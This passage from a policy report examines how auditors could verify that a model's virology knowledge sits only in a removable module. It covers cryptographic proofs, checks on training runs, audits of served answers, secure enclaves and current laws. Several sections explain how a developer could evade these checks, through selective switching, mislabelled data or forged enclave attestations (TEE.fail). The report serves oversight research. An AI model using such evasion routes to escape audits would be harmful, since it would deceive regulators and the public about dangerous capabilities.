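By the time the questions exist, the developer can no longer prepare the model for them. Luck and colleagues also work out how many questions this takes. Applied to V, suppose the developer claims a score of at most 30% with V deleted. The auditor draws *n* questions and accepts a score of up to 30% + δ. The probability of accepting a model whose true score over the whole pool is above 30% + 2δ is then at most

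2e^(−2nδ²)

The same bound applies to the probability of rejecting an honest developer. With 10,000 questions and δ = 0.02, both probabilities are below 0.001, so a pass means the true score is almost certainly no higher than 34%. With 1,000 questions, δ must be about 0.063 for the same confidence, and a pass rules out only scores above 43%.

For V, the developer also has to commit to the list *L*. Otherwise it could choose which parameters to call V after seeing the questions.

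The bigger obstacle is the supply of questions. The WMDP questions cost at least $48 each, so 10,000 new ones at that price would cost $480,000, and the auditor could use them only once because the developer sees them during the proof. At 15 minutes a question, the proofs would take over three months on one machine. The guarantee would cover only the average over the pool, not the single worst answer or any dangers the pool leaves out.

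### Checking how the developer trained the model

A developer who says that virology text never changed the core is making a claim about the training run. Human reviewers can read the training record, but the record could be false. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to test the record, called proof of training data. The developer hands over a transcript containing the data, code, settings, and checkpoints saved during training.

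The starting parameters and the order of the data have to come from a random seed, and the developer computes the seed by hashing the data itself:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), s_rand)

Each *d* is one piece of training data, and *s_rand* is a small random number that lets the developer run the same data more than once. Changing one document changes the entire order, so a developer can't take the finished model and work backwards to an innocent data set that would have produced it.

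The verifier then looks for signs of memorisation. Just after training on a text, a model predicts it unusually well, and the effect fades. Each checkpoint should therefore show this effect for the data used just before it was saved. Checking 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% of the computing power used in the original training. If a stretch of data looks suspicious, the verifier repeats the training on it from the checkpoint before it and compares the result with the checkpoint after it.

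In tests on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, these checks caught transcripts spliced together from two runs, invented checkpoints and missing data. Text secretly added to the training data is harder to catch, because the verifier can't test whether the model has memorised text that the verifier doesn't have. Repeating a stretch of training did reveal added text, even when it made up only 5% of that stretch. But Choi and colleagues concede that the checks would miss a modest amount added in a few places. This is a difficulty for V, because in Roland and colleagues' model with 800 million parameters, all the text labelled as virology made up only 0.25% of the training text.

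#### Re-running random stretches

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) checks training only by repeating parts of it. The method is meant for a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model and wants to know that the company followed instructions. The customer publishes the training rule, the seeds and the order of the data, along with commitments to the data and the starting model. The company trains the model, saves the changed parameters at regular intervals and commits to all the saved copies. A public random number selects the intervals to check only after the company has made these commitments. A committee then repeats the training in those intervals and compares its gradients with the company's.

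Honest repeats don't match exactly because different chips round numbers differently. The team measured how much honest gradients differ across ten kinds of chip, and the committee rejects any gradient that differs by much more. This check caught every shortcut the team tried, such as skipping a tenth of each batch. The team also tried an attack that steered the model towards chosen answers while staying within the limit. It changed none of the targeted answers, whereas the same attack changed 86% of them without detection under a version of Choi and colleagues' memorisation test.

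Su and colleagues estimated the cost for a fine-tuning run of a million steps on Qwen3-4B, in which about 25 million parameters changed. A committee of five checking 5% of the run added 14.3% to the total computation. If the company cheats in a share *f* of the intervals and the committee checks *q* of them, the probability of catching it is roughly

1 − (1 − f)^q

That run has 500 intervals, so the committee checks 25. The committee has about a 93% chance of catching a company that cheats in a tenth of the intervals, but only a 5% chance if the company cheats in just one. To compensate, the design requires a deposit that the company forfeits if caught. This works better against a contractor who wants to save on computing than against a developer whose main product depends on the audit. The design also needs an honest majority on the committee, and it doesn't keep the training data private.

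#### What this could show about masking

One check in the design fits some location claims very well. The committee confirms that the parameters meant to stay frozen are identical before and after training. If a developer trains a model on filtered data, commits to it, and then trains a LoRA adapter on virology, comparing the core before and after proves that the virology training left it unchanged. The comparison takes almost no computing power and requires no knowledge of the model's internals.

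This simple comparison doesn't work for GRAM and selective masking, because their cores keep learning from other text throughout the run. The auditor would instead have to repeat randomly chosen intervals of training with the masks in place. If the developer had let virology text change the core when the rule forbade it, the repeated core should differ from the developer's. GRAM also decides at random which virology batches update the core, so the committed seed would have to fix those choices too. Su and colleagues did not test masked training or the training of a large model from scratch, so someone would first have to measure how much the weights drift when such a run that followed the rules is repeated.

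Even a perfect result would only confirm that the developer followed its own rule. In GRAM, the rule lets the core learn from a good part of the virology text, so following it doesn't keep virology knowledge out of the core.

Repeating the training also cannot detect a wrong label. If the developer labelled a virology paper as general text, the rule sends it to the core both times, and the results match. Luck and colleagues note the same limit in proofs of correct training, since the developer still chooses the data. They suggest having trusted outsiders sign each record, but leave an efficient version to future work. An independent labeller could sign the labels in the same way.

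Without such signatures, the auditor has to sample. The developer commits to every document and its label, the auditor picks documents at random from the general pile, and the Merkle tree proves that each one was in it. By the rule of three, finding no virology in 3,000 documents would show with 95% confidence that less than 0.1% of the pile is virology. That bound still leaves room for a lot of virology in Roland and colleagues' 16 billion tokens. If the documents are of similar length, 0.1% is 16 million tokens, compared with the 40 million labelled as virology. Lowering the bound to 1% of the labelled amount would take about 120,000 documents, a job better suited to a classifier, with people checking a sample of its decisions.

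### Checking the model in service

All these checks concern a committed file. The public needs to know that the company's servers run that file, with V off.

Anchuri and colleagues reduce the computation needed to prove this by checking only a random path through the network. The server commits to every activation it computed for an answer. The user then picks a random output neuron and checks that its value follows from the committed parameters and the neurons feeding into it. The user moves to one of those neurons at random and repeats the check until reaching the input. Checking isolated neurons would work less well, because differences between models showed up mostly in the later layers.

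The server needs milliseconds for this instead of minutes. In experiments with Llama 2 7B and a small image classifier, the check detected models that behaved very differently from the committed one. It isn't designed to detect small differences, and it reveals some parameters and activations. The versions with and without V would behave nearly the same on most questions, so a user would at least have to ask about virology. Nobody seems to have tested whether the check would then detect V.

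Guo and colleagues' system proves only the answers an auditor asks about, leaving most unproved. The company commits to its model and keeps a small record of each calculation, at most about a kilobyte per token. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer, collects an answer and only then asks for proof. The proof checks that the recorded calculation differs from a more precise run of the committed model only by small rounding differences.

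The team tested models with up to 70 billion parameters. Keeping the records slowed the service by 1% or less. A proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the answer, but the company would need so few that the total overhead would be negligible. The prototype produces its proofs inside secure hardware, so relying on them requires trusting the chip maker as well as the mathematics. The check flagged 42–99% of answers when the team substituted a smaller model, depending on the models and the questions, but only 1–10% when it ran the right model with coarser rounding.

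Low rates can be good enough if the cheating is widespread. For a company that cheats on a share α of its answers, with a probability *d* of detecting each one, the number of audits needed to catch it with 95% confidence is

N = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − αd)

With α = 10% and d = 1%, this gives about 3,000 audits. Guo and colleagues assume that a company cheats to save money, which only pays if it cheats often. A developer who secretly switched V on for a few customers would have a different motive. If the switch affected one answer in a million, even a perfect detector would need three million audits. If the developer chose the customers by name, the auditor's accounts would never be among them. An auditor could draw past answers at random from a committed log of all traffic, but this fails if the developer serves those customers from machines that keep no log.

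### Secure hardware

An *enclave*, or trusted execution environment, is part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that the machine's owner can't look inside. It can also issue an attestation, a signed statement that it ran the program the customer wanted (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). The chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the hashes with a key that is supposed to never leave the chip. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public key, and the hashes against those of the approved software.

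Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built an audit on this. The developer and the auditor both check the enclave's attestation. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test program and questions. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record that ties together four things:

hash of the model, hash of the test program, hash of the questions → result

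Later, an enclave that serves the public loads the model only if its hash matches the record. Each answer comes with an attestation linking it to the audited model and the audit result. For V, the program in the public enclave would also have to keep the switch at 0, unless the developer loaded a file with V already deleted.

An enclave runs ordinary programs, so it can carry out tests that need too much computation for a zero-knowledge proof. The auditor's program could delete V, measure the score, fine-tune the rest for 10,000 steps and measure again, without the auditor seeing any parameters. This would provide the same evidence about exclusivity as retraining in the open, with the same limits. Schnabl and colleagues mention fine-tuning as a possible extension but didn't try it. Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on an ordinary processor and produced about two tokens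 per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. They think graphics chips that support enclaves could reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

The developer also has to make sure that the auditor's program doesn't leak the parameters. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a procedure in which both sides review and approve the code before anything runs. The side that rents the enclave can also switch it off, but has no other extra power.

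#### Enclaves in use

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind evaluation of a leading company's private model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators could not see the parameters and Google could not see the questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing institute AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2. The new pilot protects the questions well, as commit-first testing requires. But the evaluators only sent prompts and read answers, and an audit of V also has to examine the model's internals.

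Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has shown that enclaves can support part of that by running GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with tools that record activations. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the enclave slowed this work by 33–38%, compared with 5–7% for ordinary use. Most of the extra delay arose because the tools made the processor send instructions one at a time over an encrypted link, and better tools could avoid some of it. McCann-Sayles and Verma both work for the company that supplied the enclave platform, so they have an interest in the result. Pour Demain's wider design also includes steering activations and analysing which experts a model uses, so an auditor could check whether V is active on virology questions. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes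 a similar architecture and lists a problem close to the question about V, poorly removed hazardous knowledge, among those that prompting can't reliably detect.

An enclave could also run an open language model that checks the text for the auditor. The developer and auditor would first agree on the model, its instructions and a single permitted output, such as "yes" or "no". The model could then process all the developer's general text and report whether virology exceeds a stated share, without any person seeing the text. Both sides would have to trust the model's accuracy as well as the hardware. Because the model is open, the developer could test wording on its own copy until it found some that the model failed to detect as virology, so people would still need to check random documents. The attestation would cover only the text that the developer uploaded, so the auditor would also have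 to match that text to the committed training data.

#### When the attacker owns the machine

Enclaves are weakest against attackers with physical access. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that places a small device between a memory chip and its slot. The attacker must also control the operating system. SecurityWeek reported that the attack can extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, along with keys that undermine the attestations of Nvidia's graphics chips. With those keys, an attacker can run an AI model without protection and still produce attestations that look genuine. According to Schneier on Security, the attack is cheap and takes three minutes.

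*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside the scope of their protections. AMD plans no firmware update, and a software patch can't fix Intel's memory encryption.

This attack is a remote worry for most cloud customers but a central one for an audit of V, because a developer that runs its own data centre has the physical access and operating-system control the attack requires. It could forge an attestation that V was off. Even in the Gemini pilot, the enclaves ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators depended on Google not to tamper with its machines. There is no sign that Google did, but an audit meant to catch a dishonest developer would need hardware that is in someone else's building or sealed by the auditor.

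Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers and letting people choose which attestation to believe. A forger would then have to break all the enclaves to fool everyone, but breaking any one of them would be enough to steal the model file, which would include V.

### Which tool helps with which part

The table assumes that the cryptography is sound, and that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

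| Part of the claim | Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs | Checks on training | Checks on served answers | Enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Prove that the tested file is the committed one | Link the committed file to a training run | Catch frequent or large substitutions, but probably not V running for a few customers | Tie each attested answer to the audited file and settings |
| Presence | Prove the scores with and without V | Show that virology text trained V | No evidence | Can run the deletion and put-back tests in private |
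| Exclusivity | Prove only the result of each stated test | Can show that a frozen core never changed, or that sampled stretches followed the masking rule, if the labels are right | No evidence | Can run the retraining tests in private, with the usual limits |
| Coverage | Prove results only for the pool of questions | Let the auditor sample the labels | No evidence | Can search the training text in private for dangers that the labels missed |
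| Persistence | Make any change to the file detectable | Can repeat the checks for each later training run | Can continue for as long as the service runs | Can refuse to load a file that has not passed the audit |

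## What do current laws and voluntary commitments require?

An auditor can run these tests on module V only if the developer agrees or a law compels it to. None of the rules described here mentions location claims, so the developer would have to present V under more general rules, as one measure that keeps its model's risks acceptable. The European Union can now demand a model's parameters. California punishes some false statements but requires no outside test, and the main federal agreement in the United States is voluntary.

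### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models with *systemic risk*, roughly the most capable general-purpose ones. These developers must test their models (including by attacking them), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Until a European standard exists, they can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Developers who follow neither the code nor a standard must satisfy the European Commission in some other way.

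V would fit easily into the safety chapter of that code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The chapter's examples of acceptable measures include filtering the training data and giving vetted users access first. It also encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities, as V is meant to do. But every measure must be robust enough against attacks, including fine-tuning, so a low virology score on the day of release would not be enough.

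Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, and the code's terms cover a good part of the minimum request for V. Where appropriate, evaluators get activations, gradients, relevant training data and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also get enough computing power and time, with at least 20 business days suggested for most tests. They must try as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out dangerous abilities. But the developer picks the evaluators and makes the first decision about what access is adequate, and the terms do not mention a filtered model for comparison.

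Samwald and colleagues also included an exemption that could let a false location claim go unchecked. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already evaluated. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on simple benchmarks. A model whose virology knowledge is only suppressed could easily meet this condition if nobody fine-tuned it before testing. Another condition is that the new model has no known differences that could foreseeably raise the risk. A developer who had seen fine-tuning restore the knowledge could not honestly claim to meet that condition, but one who had never tried fine-tuning might believe the model met it.

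The code deals with persistence better than the other rules do. Before release, the developer writes a report for the Commission's AI Office explaining why the risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. If the developer later changes the model in a way that seriously weakens the explanation, for example by training it further or adding a tool, it must redo the assessment before the changed model goes on the market. After release, independent evaluators also get free access to the most capable version on the market, which should be the one with V if vetted laboratories can buy it. The developer can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days.

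#### What the Commission can do itself

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request any information it needs to assess compliance, which could include V's labels and training settings. Since August 2, 2026, *Article 92* has also let the AI Office evaluate a model directly when documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do these evaluations, so it doesn't have to rely on evaluators the developer picked.

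The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) sets out how much access experts can have to a model. The Commission can demand the parameters, the source code, access to the machines that host the model, and permission to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. It can ask for everything the company's own employees get, and more. Experts could then delete V, put it back and retrain the rest, although the regulation doesn't mention retraining by name. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record the evaluation, which would help keep the questions secret. When it judges an expert's independence, it has to consider any contracts the expert had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

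A false claim could lead to a large fine. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, refusing access or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission can fine developers for negligence, so a developer who sincerely believed a badly tested claim could still be fined. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

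These powers are only four months old, and the Commission may never examine V. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 also have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part, though it can meet this last requirement by reporting that none did.

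The most relevant part for V is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. The ban would apply to the claim "Our public model can't help anyone make a virus, because V is off" if that claim were false. It could also apply if the claim were misleading because it was literally true only under a very narrow definition of virology.

The ban does not apply if the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer who had only deleted V and measured the score might well believe the claim. That belief would be harder to call reasonable now that several research teams have restored suppressed knowledge with a little fine-tuning. A developer who had run a retraining test, seen it fail and kept quiet would have no such defence. The law also protects employees who handle the most serious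 safety risks and report a violation to the state's Attorney General, so such a report might reveal a failed test.

The definition of catastrophic risk offers another loophole. It covers expert-level help with a biological weapon that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, but excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Much of what V holds would come from published papers, so the developer could argue that leaking it does not legally count as a catastrophic risk. The argument is weaker if the model combines the papers into a plan that nobody has published.

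Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, and only against a large developer. The maximum is $1 million per violation. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers amended the bill to lower the maximum from $10 million and add the good-faith exception.

A large developer could still use SB 53 to make its claim more credible, because the law also penalises developers who don't follow their own frameworks. If the developer promised in its framework to retrain every public model on 300 million tokens of virology text and publish the result, skipping the test would break the law, whatever the developer believed about V. But the developer could later remove the promise by changing its framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

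New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has a similar aim. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* compared the two while both were still bills. Both required developers to report serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, and according to the comparison, both also banned false or misleading statements. Lawmakers later amended the texts, so the requirements in New York's final law may differ. In any case, reporting an incident quickly would do little to test V before release.

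### Federal commitments and bills in the United States

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". In December, the companies agreed on deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

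Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The published commitments also don't set a level of access, so a company could hire an auditor who only ever sends prompts. The controls may not concern stored knowledge at all. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes their purpose as making sure that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. A developer could ask its auditor to test V, but the published commitments don't require this, and they set no penalty for a false claim. If the developer repeated the claim in public, California's ban could still apply.

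The federal government can also examine models if developers agree. Newsday (2026) reports that an executive order in June set up voluntary vetting of the most advanced systems for national security risks, for up to a month before release. A month would be enough to delete V and retrain the rest, but outsiders can't tell whether the vetting would include anything like that. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) called on the administration to publish the vetting framework.

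Congress could replace these arrangements with binding rules, but none of the main bills on frontier AI was law as of December 4, 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, describes three: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, so a developer might offer V as a reason to approve one. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could test V much better than someone who can only chat with the model. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, though it is unclear whether that would cover virology help that a user asked for. Most of its measures would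 take 18 months to start.

### Can tests supply the assurance that the rules call for?

Most of these rules depend on evidence about how models behave. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), of the AI company Lexsi Labs, argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that such evidence can't support the most serious claims. They reviewed 21 laws, codes and commitments, comparing the access each one's evidence requires with the access independent evaluators usually get. They call the difference the *audit gap*.

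They mainly argue that a model that hides something during a test produces the same test results as a model that never had it. They accept behavioural tests for showing that an ability is present and for narrower claims, such as limits on bias, but not for showing that a model lacks hidden objectives or catastrophic abilities. By the same reasoning, behavioural tests could support a claim of presence but not one of exclusivity, because exclusivity means that something is absent.

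Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial in which a verifier repeats three kinds of internal test inside a secure enclave. Their example is a claim that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. The last column applies the tests to V:

| Evidence | What the verifier checks | Proposed minimum | What it could show about V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Whether activations predict that a prompt calls for refusal | A score of 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing | V responds to virology text |
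| Activation patching | Whether refusals drop when the verifier replaces or removes certain activations | An effect of 1.5 standard deviations | The model uses V |
| Comparison before and after training | Whether the probe's direction, or the parts involved, emerged during safety training | Any increase | V took on its role when the developer says it did |

Passing these tests would be good evidence of presence, but the tests would miss a second copy of virology in the core because none of them retrains the model without V. A GRAM model trained with a high auxiliary spread could pass all three and still fail on exclusivity.

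The computing limit would also have to change. Seth and Sankarapu suggest setting it in advance and give one day on a single H100 chip as an example. That is enough to retrain a model of about 19 billion parameters once on 300 million tokens, assuming the usual six operations per parameter per token and a chip running at 40% of its top speed. The largest models would need far more computing.

They concede that interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, is not yet mature enough to close the gap on its own, so they want a voluntary trial first. They also admit that a developer could train a model to look good on a probe, and that a test which gives the same result twice may still be measuring the wrong thing. If the trial fails, they think governments should ask developers to support narrower claims. Their expectation that enclaves would struggle with models of 405 billion parameters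 or more already looks too pessimistic, because Pour Demain's enclave handled a larger one.

#### How well they read the texts

Seth and Sankarapu's account of SB 53 is partly wrong. They write that it has no civil penalties, but the enacted text sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements. They also read it as presuming that developers can show the absence of hidden objectives, but the text requires developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish summaries. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge elsewhere that lawmakers may have chosen this kind of procedural rule on purpose. They are right that SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit before release.

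They underestimate the EU rules more seriously. They classify the Code of Practice as presuming only behavioural access, although its terms for evaluators include activations, gradients and training data. The Commission's regulation on access came out two months after their paper, so they could not have considered it. The EU now has the formal power to get as much access as any test of V requires. Their main argument still holds, because even an expert with the parameters can only report which attempts to recover the knowledge failed.

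### What a standard for location claims would need

A regulator that wanted to accept location claims as evidence could build on several of these rules. A workable standard would need at least these clauses:

| Clause | Closest existing rule | What the standard would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| The claim lists the topics and tasks it covers | The Code of Practice requires developers to consider biological risks | The evaluator's right to test neighbouring dangers |
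| The public model relearns no faster than a filtered one | The Code requires robustness to attacks such as fine-tuning | The text, the number of tokens and steps, and a pass mark |
| The developer commits to the parameters, and to the list that makes up V, before the evaluator draws questions | None | The whole clause |
| Evaluators can delete V, reattach it, retrain the rest and inspect the labels | The Commission can demand this much for its own evaluations | The same right for independent evaluators, and a stated AI Assurance Level for each audit |
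| A low score alone never exempts a model from outside testing | The Code's exemption for similar models points the other way | Proof that the low score survives harmless fine-tuning |
| Evaluators have no recent contracts with the developer | The Commission considers this when it appoints experts | The same check on auditors that companies hire, and payment that doesn't depend on the developer |
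| The finding expires when the model, its tools or the users with access to V change | The Code requires a new report after major changes | Logs of when V runs, and for whom |
| The developer discloses every relevant test, including those that failed | SB 53 and Article 101 penalise misleading statements | No good-faith defence for a developer who never ran a retraining test |

The pass mark for retraining would probably cause the most argument. If the standard required the public model to need at least 80% as much text as a filtered model to relearn the subject, selective masking would have passed in Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, and RMU would have failed by a wide margin. Their models were small, so a regulator would need results from much larger ones to defend any particular figure.
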